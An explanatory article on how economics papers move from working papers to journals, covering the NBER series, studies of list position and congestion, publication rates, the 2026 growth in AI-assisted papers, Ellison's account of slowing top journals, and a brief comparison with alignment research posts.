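# Working papers and slow journals in economics, and whether alignment research can use the same two-tier system

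## How an economics paper moves from working paper to journal

In economics, a working paper is a complete research paper that its authors release before any journal has accepted it. It can remain a working paper for years while journal editors and referees (outside experts who advise the editors) review it. In this two-tier system, working papers get research to readers quickly, and a small set of demanding journals decides much later which papers meet their standards.

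Working papers arose because peer review commonly takes several years and an author may have to try several journals in turn, according to RePEc (2019), an online index of economics research. Economists at first shared printed copies with friends and colleagues. Institutions then began to issue the papers in numbered series, and one of the earliest, from the Cowles Foundation, dates from 1955. By 2019 RePEc listed more than 5,000 series.

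### What counts as a working paper

A working paper looks like a journal article because it is usually the manuscript that the authors are about to send to a journal or have already sent. It has an abstract, a discussion of earlier work, the data and methods (or the formal model and its proofs), results and a reference list. The American Economic Review's *Submission Guidelines* require the paper itself to include the data sources, variable definitions, methods and proofs, so that readers don't need a supplement. The journal's average article is 35 or 36 typeset pages long. Authors who hope to publish there will have done most of this work before they post anything.

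This separates a working paper from a rough draft, which may have missing tables and unfinished proofs, and which an author shows to a supervisor or a few friends. Authors of a working paper expect strangers to read, cite and criticise it. A blog post is also public, but its writer can make a single argument in a thousand words, link to the evidence and leave out the checks. The post may well be right, but a sceptical reader usually can't test it from the text alone. A working paper should contain enough for that reader to start testing it.

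An economist needs nobody's approval to call a paper a working paper. Some series are selective about whose papers they take, such as that of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. But an economist can also just put a paper on a personal website and list it on a CV as a working paper, as a contributor to the World Bank's development blog pointed out. The institutions warn readers not to mistake posting for endorsement. NBER papers carry a notice that they are "circulated for discussion and comment purposes" and have not been peer-reviewed. IZA, a labour economics institute in Germany, asks anyone who cites its discussion papers (another name for working papers) to allow for their provisional character.

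### From first draft to version of record

Well before submitting a paper to a journal, authors present drafts at seminars and conferences, where other economists question the data, assumptions and interpretation. Cawley (2016), in *A Guide and Advice for Economists*, tells PhD students that they will quickly learn from these presentations what other people consider the weak points. Cawley also suggests that they find readers who have never seen the work, since students are likely to have blind spots about their own research. After some rounds of feedback, authors post the paper in a working paper series or on their own sites, and they submit it to a journal at about the same time or some months later.

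To submit a paper to the American Economic Review, for example, costs $200 for members of the American Economic Association in high-income countries and $300 for non-members. Under the journal's *Editorial Policy*, the editor assigns the paper to a coeditor, who handles it through to the final decision. The coeditor first decides whether to send it to referees. A rejection without outside review is called a desk rejection. Reasons include a low chance of meeting the journal's standard and a topic too narrow for its audience, so a desk rejection doesn't necessarily mean that anyone found a mistake. The journal desk-rejected 34 percent of submissions in 2025, according to the World Bank's *The State of Development Journals 2026* (2026). It received 2,114 papers that year and published 115.

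If the paper survives, referees read it and write anonymous reports for the coeditor. The authors may not be anonymous to the referees, because a referee can search for the title and find the working paper with the authors' names on it. The World Bank contributor gave this as the reason journals were abandoning double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's identity. The American Economic Association has since launched a three-year randomised trial of hiding authors' names.

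Once the referee reports arrive, the coeditor may reject the paper or send a revise and resubmit, which asks for changes and another round of review. The changes can be large, such as a new dataset, a proof under weaker assumptions, or a different statistical method throughout. At the American Economic Review, the coeditor must consult a second coeditor before issuing a paper's first revise and resubmit. The decision is good news for the authors, but Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022) warn in *Publishing Economics* that many of these invitations never lead to publication in a top journal. Among the 241 articles they traced through three leading journals, the typical one needed three rounds (a submission and two resubmissions), and nearly a quarter needed a fourth.

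A satisfied coeditor accepts the paper conditionally. A data editor then checks whether the authors have supplied the data and code that the journal requires, so that others can repeat the computations. After final acceptance, the journal typesets and publishes the article as the version of record, the fixed text that others treat as definitive and cite.

The working paper generally stays online after the journal version appears, and the two can differ in substance. For example, *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2021) came out as an NBER working paper in August 2021, and by June 2022 the *Journal of Economic Literature* had accepted a revised manuscript. In the working paper's abstract, authors who took longer over revisions ended up with less influential articles, but in the accepted manuscript's abstract, delays had no relation to how much attention an article later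 received. The description of the slowest publication times also changed, from "disgraceful" to "awful". Whether a referee prompted these changes or the authors had second thoughts, anyone who read only the 2021 version saw a stronger claim than the one in the accepted manuscript.

### One journal at a time

The American Economic Review will not consider a paper that is under consideration at another journal, which is the normal rule in economics. The rule is reasonable because each referee report takes a lot of skilled work, and if authors could submit to five journals at once, five sets of referees might review a paper that only one journal could publish. But authors have to submit to journals one at a time, so their waits add up instead of overlapping.

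In a hypothetical case, an economist posts a paper on the effects of a minimum wage as a working paper and submits it to Journal A the same day. Journal A rejects it after review, and Journal B accepts it after two revisions.

| Month | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The author posts the working paper and submits it to Journal A | – |
| 4 | Journal A rejects it after reading referees' reports | 4 months with Journal A |
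| 7 | The author repairs what the referees criticised and submits to Journal B | 3 months with the author |
| 11 | Journal B sends a revise and resubmit | 4 months with Journal B |
| 20 | The author resubmits with new data and analysis | 9 months with the author |
| 23 | Journal B asks for a second revision | 3 months with Journal B |
| 29 | The author resubmits again | 6 months with the author |
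| 31 | Journal B accepts the paper | 2 months with Journal B |
| 36 | The article appears in an issue | 5 months in production |

Journal B's pace is ordinary for a top journal. Its totals of nine months with the journal, 15 with the author and five in production match the averages for accepted papers at *Econometrica* in the Econometric Society's *Report of the Editors 2023–2024* (2025).

Journal B's own records would show 24 months from submission to acceptance, but the author waited 31. The paper spent the first seven months at Journal A, which doesn't track what happens to the papers it rejects, so statistics that count only from submission to the publishing journal usually leave those months out. Hadavand and colleagues make the same point about lower-ranked journals, which look faster than the leading ones but publish many articles that other journals have already rejected. If the author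 could have submitted to both journals on day one, and Journal B had made the same decisions at the same speed, the paper would have been accepted in month 24.

Assuming only one rejection is also rather optimistic. Leading journals reject more than 90% of papers, and each further rejection after full review would add perhaps another half year. A desk rejection takes less time, often only weeks. The worst outcome is a rejection after a revise and resubmit, because the author may have spent a year on one journal's requests and must then start again with different referees who want different things.

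Journals can save some refereeing work by using reports from an earlier submission. Authors who submit to the *American Economic Review* after trying a journal outside its association may include the earlier referee reports and decision letter, though the coeditor may ignore them. *Econometrica* will transfer its reports on a rejected paper to either of two sister journals if the author asks. Neither arrangement lets two journals consider a paper at once. Four learned societies, including the American Economic Association, appointed a joint committee on the wider problem. The Econometric Society released the committee's report, *Improving the Publication Process in Economics*, in 2025.

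### The top five, first jobs and tenure

Economists put up with this because an acceptance is valuable, above all at the journals they call the top five: the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Hadavand and colleagues found that these journals accept about six percent of submissions on average.

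New PhD economists apply for academic jobs with a job market paper, a single, usually unpublished paper that shows what they can do. Cawley tells candidates that employers will judge them overwhelmingly on this paper and how well they present it.

Tenure is a permanent academic post, which a university grants or refuses after roughly six years of probation. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) studied the careers of economists hired by the 35 leading US departments and found that publishing in the top five journals strongly influences who receives tenure.

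An economist may get a first job based on a working paper, then keep or lose that job depending on journal acceptances.

### Circulation and certification

Any publication system has two jobs: circulation, which makes research available for others to read and use, and certification, a journal's public judgment that a paper meets its standard. When journals existed only on paper, few people outside an author's circle could see a manuscript, so an article reached most of its readers in the same issue that certified it.

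In economics they have come apart. Ithaka S+R (2015), a research organisation that studies universities and libraries, interviewed 24 people in and around the field, among them faculty, students, publishers and librarians. It concluded that economists use working papers to communicate their newest research, while journal articles remain the version of record and the basis for assessing scholars. That is a small group, but data on readership point the same way. Lusher, Yang and Carrell (2021), in *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, looked at views and downloads of NBER papers and found that working papers substitute to a significant extent for the dissemination that publication used to provide. (Their evidence on this point is descriptive.)

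In the invented example, a specialist can read and cite the minimum wage paper from month 0. Someone who can't judge the statistics, perhaps a journalist or a dean, must wait until month 31 for a journal's verdict. Hadavand and colleagues argue for this reason that working papers do little to undo the harm of slow journals. The papers lack standing with university administrators and the media and, they think, with other scholars. There are also too many for readers to keep up with the good ones easily. An economist who only wants to follow a specialism can probably tolerate the delay more easily than a young one who needs a journal publication on their CV.

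Alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and remain safe, already circulates quickly. Much of it appears as posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where other researchers can comment within hours, and some of it also becomes formal papers. The field might follow economics by using forum posts to circulate ideas and formal papers to certify the ones that hold up, but moving from the first to the second would take more writing than it does in economics. An economist's working paper and journal article are versions of the same document, so an author who posts the first has already written most of the second. A forum post may be a few pages of argument with no proofs, data or review of earlier work, so somebody would still have to write the paper.

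## The NBER series: who can post, who gets read and what is later published

The best-known working paper series belongs to the NBER, a private non-profit organisation founded in 1920 and based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the NBER, it is a network of more than 1,900 academic economists, whom it calls affiliates. They hold university posts and circulate new findings mainly through the working papers. Finna's library catalogue entry, *NBER working papers series*, dates the first paper to June 1973. By the end of November 2026 the numbering had passed 36,000.

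The series lets affiliates circulate papers without waiting for a journal or going through the NBER's own review, in which official publications are submitted to the board of directors for approval. According to an NBER help page, the aim is to show other economists preliminary results so they can discuss them and suggest revisions before publication. Each paper therefore carries a notice that it is circulated for comment and has not been peer-reviewed.

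Before issuing a paper, NBER staff check that its authors have disclosed their funding and any financial interests that bear on the research. They also check that it doesn't recommend policies, though it may report what a policy does. An author can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate but can't tell a government to reject it, and nobody at the NBER checks whether the estimate is right.

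Papers become free to everyone after 18 months, according to NBER's *Working Papers* page. Before that, journalists, US government employees, residents of low-income countries and people at subscribing universities can read them for free, and anyone else can read three a year. Authors keep the copyright, according to another NBER page, so many also post a free copy on their own websites.

### Who can post

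Only NBER affiliates may release papers in the series. The NBER considers nominations once a year, and committees of senior economists in each field choose the new affiliates. In recent years they have picked about 65 people a year from more than 350 nominees, so fewer than one in five gets in. Nominees must have their main academic post at a North American college or university, which rules out a professor in London or an economist at a central bank. About 80 percent of affiliates are tenured.

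Outsiders can still appear in the series as coauthors. For example, the study of the weekly email described below first circulated as an NBER working paper. One of its authors, Patrick Gaulé, worked at an institute in Prague, and another, Jonathan Gruber, was at MIT and the NBER.

So the first tier of the two-tier system has its own filter, at least in its most prominent series. The NBER chooses who can post rather than judging each paper as a journal does, so it accepts a weak paper by an affiliate but not a strong one by an outsider without an affiliated coauthor. A reader who sees the NBER's name on a paper knows that a committee once thought well of one of the authors. That is useful when there are too many papers to read, but the committee didn't judge the paper itself.

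Three other large series work in a similar way. IZA, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) and the Munich-based network CESifo take papers from their network members, who join by invitation. Universities and research institutes issue most of the remaining series, usually for their own staff, as open-access.network's *Open Access in Economics and Business Studies* explains.

SSRN, a repository owned by the publisher Elsevier, is far more open, since practically anyone with an account can upload a paper. In *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a contributor to the blog Economist Writing Every Day counted 258 working papers by Polson on SSRN. The NBER wouldn't need to consider a case like this, because it would already have decided whether to trust the author. arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science as well as economics,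 is less open than SSRN but more open than the NBER. Its moderators screen submissions for topic and form but don't judge whether the results are correct. RePEc is an index, so economists usually get a paper into it by posting in a series it covers.

Another field that copied the NBER's arrangement would have to decide who selects the researchers allowed to post, and what record to judge them on. The NBER's committees presumably look at a nominee's publications, so past success with journals would help determine who gets the best way to avoid waiting on journals.

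### The Monday email

Each Monday the NBER emails a list of the week's new papers to more than 50,000 subscribers. Most probably don't have time to read every abstract. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a paper gains readers simply by being listed first.

The order of the NBER's list had nothing to do with quality, so the researchers could test whether position alone attracted readers. If an editor had put the best papers at the top, nobody could have separated the effect of position from that of quality. Instead, staff checked each paper for disclosure, policy recommendations and earlier publication. When a staff member recorded that the checks were complete, a database gave the paper the next available number, and the Monday email listed the papers by number. A paper's place therefore depended on when it arrived and how quickly it cleared the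 checks relative to other papers, which its authors knew nothing about. The employee who made the lists told the researchers that no author had ever asked about the ranking or requested a place.

The researchers also looked for signs that the order wasn't random. A highly cited author was no more likely than anyone else to come first. The day of submission and the length of the delay predicted a paper's place, so the researchers adjusted for both. They compared papers only with others in the same email. For views and downloads, they used 2,110 papers from 2013 and 2014. For citations, which take longer to build up, they used papers from 2012 and 2013.

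The first paper on the list received about 33 percent more views, 30 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than it would have received elsewhere on the list. The citation figure is the least certain and could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 percent. The last paper got a smaller boost in views and downloads. This suggests that people skim the list, looking at the top and perhaps the bottom.

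When Feenberg and colleagues looked only at subscribers with university email addresses, who are more likely to be specialists, the first paper's advantage in views fell only slightly, from about 34 to 28 percent in their fullest model. The advantage was larger in weeks with more than 20 papers.

Universities use citation counts in promotion decisions, so a 27 percent gain in citations from a clerical accident is a bit alarming. The NBER responded by randomising the order of papers in each announcement from September 2015.

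### Crowded weeks

Randomizing the order of the list doesn't shorten it. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, by Lusher, Yang and Carrell, studies what happens to a paper that comes out in the same week as many others. It uses 16,403 NBER papers from 799 weeks between 2004 and 2019, or about 20.5 a week.

The researchers also defend a causal reading by noting that affiliates submit papers without knowing how many colleagues have done the same that week, so they can't choose a Monday with few papers. Some seasons are reliably busier, and the series has grown over the years, so the researchers adjusted for the calendar week and the year. As a check, they confirmed that the number of papers in the *following* week, which should have no effect, didn't predict how a paper did.

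The effects stated in their paper are somewhat too large. The authors read each coefficient as the effect of doubling the number of papers, but the regressions use the natural logarithm of that number, so each coefficient gives the effect of multiplying it by about 2.7. Doubling it produces roughly 70 percent of that effect.

| Outcome for each paper | Effect of doubling the week's papers, as published | The same effect, recalculated |
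|---|---|---|
| Abstract views on RePEc in six months | down nearly 5% | down about 3% |
| Downloads on RePEc in six months | down nearly 6% | down about 4% |
| Chance of any media coverage (average 15%) | down 4.7 points | down 3.3 points |
| Chance of later publication (average 74%) | down 2.1 points | down 1.5 points |
| Citations | down 7.5% | down about 5% |

In busy weeks, papers by prominent authors lost as much attention as the rest. The researchers conclude that readers don't simply skip the weaker papers and focus on the important ones.

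Marginal Revolution's *Slow economists, crowding each other out* responded to the study by asking whether less attention for each paper is necessarily bad. Going by the recalculated numbers, it mostly isn't. If twice as many papers each get 3 percent fewer views, total views rise by about 94 percent, so readers on RePEc nearly keep up with the extra papers. Journalists don't keep up as well. About three papers would get some coverage in a week with 20, and fewer than five in a week with 40.

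This depends on RePEc being a fair guide to NBER readers in general, and it may not be. The average paper in the congestion study had 43 abstract views on RePEc in its first six months, while Feenberg and colleagues recorded an average of 921 for papers on the NBER's own site. Crowding could be worse among people who start from the email, because its list gets longer when more papers come out.

The effect on publication is the most surprising result and probably the weakest. It only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. It is also hard to see why a busy Monday would affect a journal's decision years later, when the effect on views disappears within six months. Perhaps papers with fewer early readers get fewer useful comments, but the study has no direct evidence of that.

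### How many working papers reach a journal

Some working papers are never published in any other form. Baumann and Wohlrabe (2020), in *Vom Working Paper zum Zeitschriftenartikel* ("From working paper to journal article"), traced nearly 29,000 papers that the NBER, CEPR, IZA and CESifo issued between 2000 and 2012. They started with RePEc, which links a working paper to a journal article if the authors' names match and the titles are similar.

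| Series | Papers | Linked to a journal article | Linked to a top five article |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER | 11,208 | 50.1% | 10.6% |
| CEPR | 6,831 | 51.6% | 6.3% |
| IZA | 7,018 | 46.7% | 2.4% |
| CESifo | 3,820 | 49.8% | 1.7% |

These automatic links miss the many papers whose titles changed during review. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 100 unlinked papers from each series and searched for them by hand, comparing abstracts and checking authors' websites. They found journal articles for 36 percent of the sample and book chapters for another 9 percent. Combining the automatic links with the hand search, they estimate that about two-thirds of the working papers reached a journal and 8 percent became book chapters. They found no published version of the remaining quarter.

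By the same calculation, about 67 percent of NBER papers later appear in journals, 16 percent appear in books and 17 percent have no later version. Lusher and colleagues estimate that 26 percent are never published, but they relied on RePEc's records, so they probably missed some papers that were published under new titles.

The four series hardly differ in the share of papers that reached some journal, but the share that reached a top five journal differs by a factor of six. The NBER's selection of people seems to matter much more for reaching the top five than for getting published at all. Even so, only about one NBER paper in ten had a link to a top five article. Some of the others will have been published there under a new title, but most papers in the most exclusive series go to other journals or to none.

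As for how long it takes, seven years seems to be enough for nearly all the papers that will ever make it. The researchers collected their data in 2019, so a paper from 2000 had had about 19 years to reach a journal and one from 2012 only about seven. If many papers needed longer than seven years, the recent ones would show a lower publication rate, and the rate was almost flat across the whole period. (A rise in the underlying rate could have hidden such a drop, though there is no particular reason to expect one.)

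Some papers in the missing quarter surely failed review at several journals before their authors gave up. But authors also merge two or three working papers into one article, and some rewrite a paper so thoroughly that nobody could match the versions. A reader who finds an old working paper with no journal version usually can't tell which of these happened, or whether the author ever submitted it to a journal.

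### Reaching readers without a journal

Authors who can already reach thousands of readers may wonder whether a journal is worth the trouble. *Is Peer Review in Decline?*, by the MIT economist Glenn Ellison, was released as a working paper in 2007 and published in a journal in 2011. It found that economists in the highest-ranked departments published less in several leading journals in the early 2000s than in the early 1990s. By the early 2000s they published very few papers in the top field journals, which each cover one specialism. Harvard's economists also published fewer papers in the top general-interest journals than a decade before, both in number and as a share of the total.

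Ellison attributes this to the internet. Once papers could go online, a Harvard professor could reach readers immediately without a journal. Journals still offered certification, but that is worth less to someone who already has tenure and a reputation, and journals had also become slower. For such an author, a second-choice journal might no longer be worth a year of revisions.

Other explanations are possible. Economists at other departments may have improved and taken some of the journal space, or longer revisions may have left economists at the leading departments with time for fewer papers. Ellison found several patterns in publication and citation data that fit the internet explanation but don't rule out the others.

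Download data from a later period support at least the first half of Ellison's argument, that authors can find readers without a journal. Lusher and colleagues found that, among NBER papers that were later published in a journal, the working paper was downloaded about twice as often in its first year as the journal version was in its first year. They counted only downloads through RePEc, so they missed people who went straight to the journal's website.

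One objection is that this only works for people who are already well known. If a new assistant professor at a little-known university posts a paper on SSRN, the NBER won't put it in the Monday email, and most economists won't recognise the name. This author still needs a journal to find readers and to get tenure. Even within the NBER series, authors with more previous papers tend to get more views.

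This objection seems right, and Ellison's hypothesis was already about high-profile authors. The economists who can most easily do without journals are largely those who have already done well in them. If a field relied on working papers alone, newcomers would lose journals as a way to become known, unless the field found another way to identify good work by unknown people.

### The 2026 counts

Many economists expect a surge in papers because AI tools can now draft text and write code. In a June 2026 blog post, *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, a finance economist at Yale, tried to measure whether this has happened. The number of papers was already rising before anyone used AI, so the post compares growth before and after 2024.

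The number of new NBER papers grew by 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 9 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. For economics papers on arXiv, the growth rate rose from 14 to 19 percent. In both cases, the number of papers after two years was only 8 or 9 percent above the old trend. Growth on SSRN rose from roughly 5 percent a year to about 10 percent, but this is the least reliable figure because it comes from a handful of archived copies of SSRN's own totals. Machine learning papers on arXiv grew by 18 percent a year in both periods, though one might have expected the biggest jump there.

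The NBER limits who can post. It adds about 65 affiliates a year to a network of more than 1,900, or a little over 3 percent before anyone leaves. The NBER's 9 percent growth therefore means more papers per affiliate, though not necessarily more work on each paper. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), a follow-up to the June post, found that research output per author had risen since late 2022 mostly because teams of coauthors had grown.

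Journal submissions showed even less sign of a flood. Submissions to the *American Economic Review* had risen recently but in 2025 were still below their 2018 peak. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that higher submission fees may explain part of the earlier fall. Submissions had grown more clearly at two of the American Economic Association's other journals, on applied economics and economic policy.

A count of papers can miss a change in how economists write them, so by September Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, had run NBER and arXiv economics papers through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. (Pangram supplied $5,000 of free credits for the work.) The program flagged almost no papers from 2022. Among the latest papers, it flagged at least one 300-word passage in roughly 25 percent of those from NBER and almost 50 percent of those on arXiv. The estimate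 that AI writing appears in 25 to 50 percent of working papers as of summer 2026 comes from these results. One flagged passage is enough for a paper to count, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the text AI wrote.

Far fewer authors mention using AI. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had language models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER papers from January 2018 to October 2026. The share of papers whose authors disclosed using AI there rose from zero to about one in twenty. Authors may not think that polishing a paragraph deserves a mention. The American Economic Association also asks about AI use when authors submit to its journals, often after the working paper has come out.

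Later in September, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) revised the June view. The latest numbers showed "substantial growth" in working papers, though it was uneven across outlets, and less dramatic growth in submissions to journals and conferences. That same day, a horrified friend had reported 44 new NBER papers.

A week with 44 new papers was unusually busy, but the NBER's numbering suggests that ordinary weeks have become busier too. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), dated 1 June, is number 35275, and *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026), dated 30 November, is number 36083. That is 808 papers in 26 weeks, or about 31 a week, compared with about 20.5 a week between 2004 and 2019.

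Submission growth may be further along in other fields. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* describes an analysis by the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, which found that submissions have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while quality has fallen. Economics journals haven't seen submissions grow that much, but they are unlikely to publish many more articles in the short run. If the number of working papers keeps growing at the 2026 rate, the share published in journals will probably fall below the two-thirds that Baumann and Wohlrabe found.

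## The top five journals: why acceptance takes about two years

A paper published in one of the top five journals now takes about two years, on average, to go from first submission to acceptance. In the early 1970s, this typically took six to nine months.

### The slowdown from 1970 to 1999

*The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process* (Ellison, 2002) measured the change using editors' reports and the records of individual papers. The table gives the mean number of months from submission to acceptance, including the time authors spent on revisions.

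| Journal | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | – | 9.5 | 13.3 | 20.3 |
| *American Economic Review* | – | 13.5 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
| *Econometrica* | 8.8 | 14.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 10.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 28.8 |

(The *Econometrica* figures are slightly too low because they stop when the author sends in the final revision. The same goes for the 1970 figure for the *Review of Economic Studies*. The *American Economic Review*'s 1980 figure is really from 1979.)

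The averages rose because nearly all papers took longer, not because a few had extreme delays. At the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1975, the most common wait for acceptance was four to six months, and 70 percent of accepted papers waited no more than a year. In 1995, only three of the journal's 28 papers took less than 16 months. Most took between 16 and 32 months, and a substantial group took three to five years.

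Most of the slowdown came from journals asking for more and larger revisions. Ellison found that slow refereeing, which many economists would blame first, was a fairly small part of the problem. *Econometrica* took about as long to reach a first decision in the late 1990s as in the late 1970s. Since 1986, the increase in first-decision times at the *American Economic Review* was only about 15 percent as large as the increase in total time from submission to acceptance. Slow first decisions mattered more at the *Journal of Political Economy*, where they probably accounted for at least a quarter of the slowdown between 1979 and 1995.

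The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*'s old index cards show how new this practice is. In 1960 the journal took 3.6 months on average to accept a paper. Its editors often accepted a paper first and asked for changes afterwards, and only five of the papers it published that year had received a revise and resubmit. By 1997 authors made two revisions on average before the journal accepted a paper. One senior economist told Ellison that it looked odd for young economists to list a revise and resubmit on their CVs, because it would once have been embarrassing to admit that the first submission had something wrong with it.

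Editors and referees also wrote longer comments over time. When the *Journal of Political Economy* asked for what Ellison considered a relatively small revision to the slowdown study itself, the editor's letter and the referees' reports ran to more than 3,800 words. Equivalent letters from colleagues' files contained 351 words of advice for a paper from 1960 and 755 for one from 1972. Two old papers can't establish much, but the difference fits the rest of the evidence.

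The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* is the exception in the table. It slowed down like its rivals until new editors took over in 1991, but by 1997 its average time to acceptance had fallen to just under a year. The editors made first decisions much faster and judged many revisions without going back to referees. Authors still revised about twice, slightly more often than in 1990, which suggests that two rounds of revision don't have to take two years.

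### Four explanations that leave most of it unexplained

The time from submission to acceptance at most top journals rose by 12 to 18 months between 1970 and 1999. Ellison tested four explanations that other economists had suggested: a fairer process, more complex papers, a larger profession and easier revisions.

In the old days, according to the first explanation, an editor could rely on an author's reputation and accept a well-connected economist's paper quickly. Editors who judge every paper on its merits need longer. If this is what happened, authors from outside the leading departments should have gained ground, but they didn't. Authors at the top eight universities wrote 27 percent of the pages in three of the top journals in the 1970s and 34 percent in the 1990s. Nor did well-known authors lose a fast lane, because they had barely had one in the 1970s. (The data cover only papers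 that the journals accepted, so they can't rule out favouritism in the decision itself.)

The growing complexity of papers explains a little more of the slowdown. Articles roughly doubled in length, and each extra page was associated with about five more days in review, which would account for two months of the slowdown. The rise in coauthored papers, from 30 to about 60 percent of the total, might account for another week or two. These estimates may be too high, since a long review can itself make a paper longer as the author adds material to satisfy referees.

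If economics had become much harder to follow, economists should also have narrowed their interests, but Ellison found little sign of that in what they published. Papers outside the editor's own field didn't take longer either. One editor thought they were quicker, if anything, because an editor could always find something to improve in a paper in their own specialty. With an international trade paper, if the referees had few comments, the editor just had to say yes or no.

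Growth of the profession could have slowed acceptance in two ways, by giving editors more papers to handle or by increasing competition for space. Editors didn't have many more papers to handle, because submissions hadn't risen much overall and most journals had appointed more editors. But competition for space had increased. *Econometrica* went from 74 full-length articles a year in the 1970s to 46 in the 1990s, and the *Journal of Political Economy* went from 71 to 48. The top journals' lead in citations had also grown. In 1970 and 1980, articles in good field journals and second-tier general journals received about 30 percent fewer citations than articles in the top five, and by 1998 about 70 percent fewer.

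Journals that rose in the rankings tended to slow down, so Ellison attributes three or four months of the slowdown to competition. However, the relationship appears only without the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in the 1990s, when it rose to the top of the rankings while speeding up. Leaving it out is defensible because fast decisions may have attracted better papers, but the estimate is a bit fragile if it depends on dropping one journal.

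Competition has increased further since then. *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics* (Card and DellaVigna, 2013) found that submissions to the top five nearly doubled between 1990 and 2012. The number of articles the journals published fell from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300, and the acceptance rate fell from 15 to 6 percent. These figures imply that submissions rose from roughly 2,700 a year to 5,000. If the journals had still published 400 articles, they would have accepted about 8 percent of submissions, so most of the fall in the acceptance rate came from the growth in submissions.

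The last explanation is that revising a paper became easier. In 1970, an extensive revision meant having the paper retyped, and running new regressions was laborious. Word processors and statistical software reduced this work. Working papers also gave editors less reason to hurry. Sensible editors might have responded to both changes by asking for more revisions.

But Ellison spoke to current or former editors at all the top general journals, and none remembered deciding to do so. Most hadn't even noticed that the process had become much slower. Editors at the *Journal of Political Economy* had, and in 1981 they called the trend "most unsatisfactory". Software should also have made more difference to empirical papers than to theory, but within each journal the two kinds of paper took about equally long. Ellison still suspects that easier revision explains some of the slowdown, but hasn't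 found a good way to estimate how much.

The explanations with solid support add up to five or six months, or about a third of the slowdown.

### How standards might drift: the q-r model

A companion paper, *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (Ellison, 2002), proposed that economists may have gradually come to expect more revision, much as fashions change. This drift might explain much of the rest of the slowdown without any outside cause.

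The model describes a paper with two numbers. The first, q, is the importance of its main idea. The second, r, covers what authors usually improve in revision, such as robustness checks (tests of whether a result survives different assumptions or methods), extensions, exposition and discussion of related work. Referees consider a paper good enough if

α × q + (1 − α) × r ≥ z

where α is the weight economists put on ideas, between 0 and 1, and z is the bar. Authors have a limited amount of time. They spend some of it developing the idea before they submit and can spend the rest on revision, which raises r but can't change q. Referees work out how much r a paper needs, given its q, and ask for it. The editor then accepts the best papers until the journal is full.

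Nothing in this setup determines α. Authors will spend their time on whichever economists believe matters more, ideas or polish, and referees will reward them for it, so either belief can last indefinitely.

Economists learn the weights from what referees demand of their own papers, and from which of the papers they referee get accepted. Ellison then adds one small bias by having authors think their own papers are slightly better than they are.

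An invented example, which exaggerates the speed, shows how this produces a drift. Suppose economists score q and r from 0 to 10 and weight them equally, so α is 0.5. The bar z is 6, so q and r must add up to 12. An author with an idea worth 8 gets accepted by raising r to 4. But the author overrates the paper's polish, thinking r reached 5, and concludes that journals require a total of 13. Other authors make the same mistake, and they all start asking for 13 when they referee. The journal has room for three of the next four papers.

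| Paper | Idea (q) | Polish referees ask for | Polish the author achieves | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 4 | 13 | Accept |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 | 13 | Accept |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 12 | Accept, to fill the journal |
| D | 5 | 8 | 6 | 11 | Reject |

The referees didn't expect the editor to accept paper C. It has the weakest idea of the three accepted papers and the most polish. Surprise acceptances will usually be papers like this, because a paper with a strong idea can meet even an inflated standard, so accepting it surprises no one.

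The referees now want a rule that explains why A and B had to reach 13 and why C got in with 12. Lowering the bar to 12 would explain C but not the demands on A and B. If they instead give polish more weight by setting α at 0.4, and keep the bar at 6, A scores 6.0, B scores 6.2, C scores 6.0 and D scores 5.6. This rule fits all four decisions, and under it A needed all the polish it was asked for and B needed nearly all.

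So the referees adopt the new rule. An author with an idea worth 9 must now raise r to 4, when 3 was enough under the original rule. An author with an idea worth 5 needs slightly less polish than before. Authors respond by spending less time on ideas and more on revision. They also keep overrating their own papers, so referees soon set the standard slightly too high again, and the weight on ideas falls a little further.

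The drift stops when no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance after revision. From then on, surprise acceptances no longer come mainly from papers with weak ideas, so referees lower the bar without changing the weights. In Ellison's simulation, the weight on ideas takes about 200 periods to fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the drift ends at around 0.34.

### What would count against the model

The model fits the fact that editors never decided to slow down. It also fits some differences between fields. In the 1990s, papers on urban economics took 14 months on average at the top five, and papers on econometrics took 26. Even within economic theory, the averages ranged from 17 months for welfare economics to 28 for general equilibrium. Economists mostly referee papers in their own field, so separate habits could develop in each. Ellison thinks differences in complexity are less likely to explain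 the gaps between neighbouring subfields, though they might contribute.

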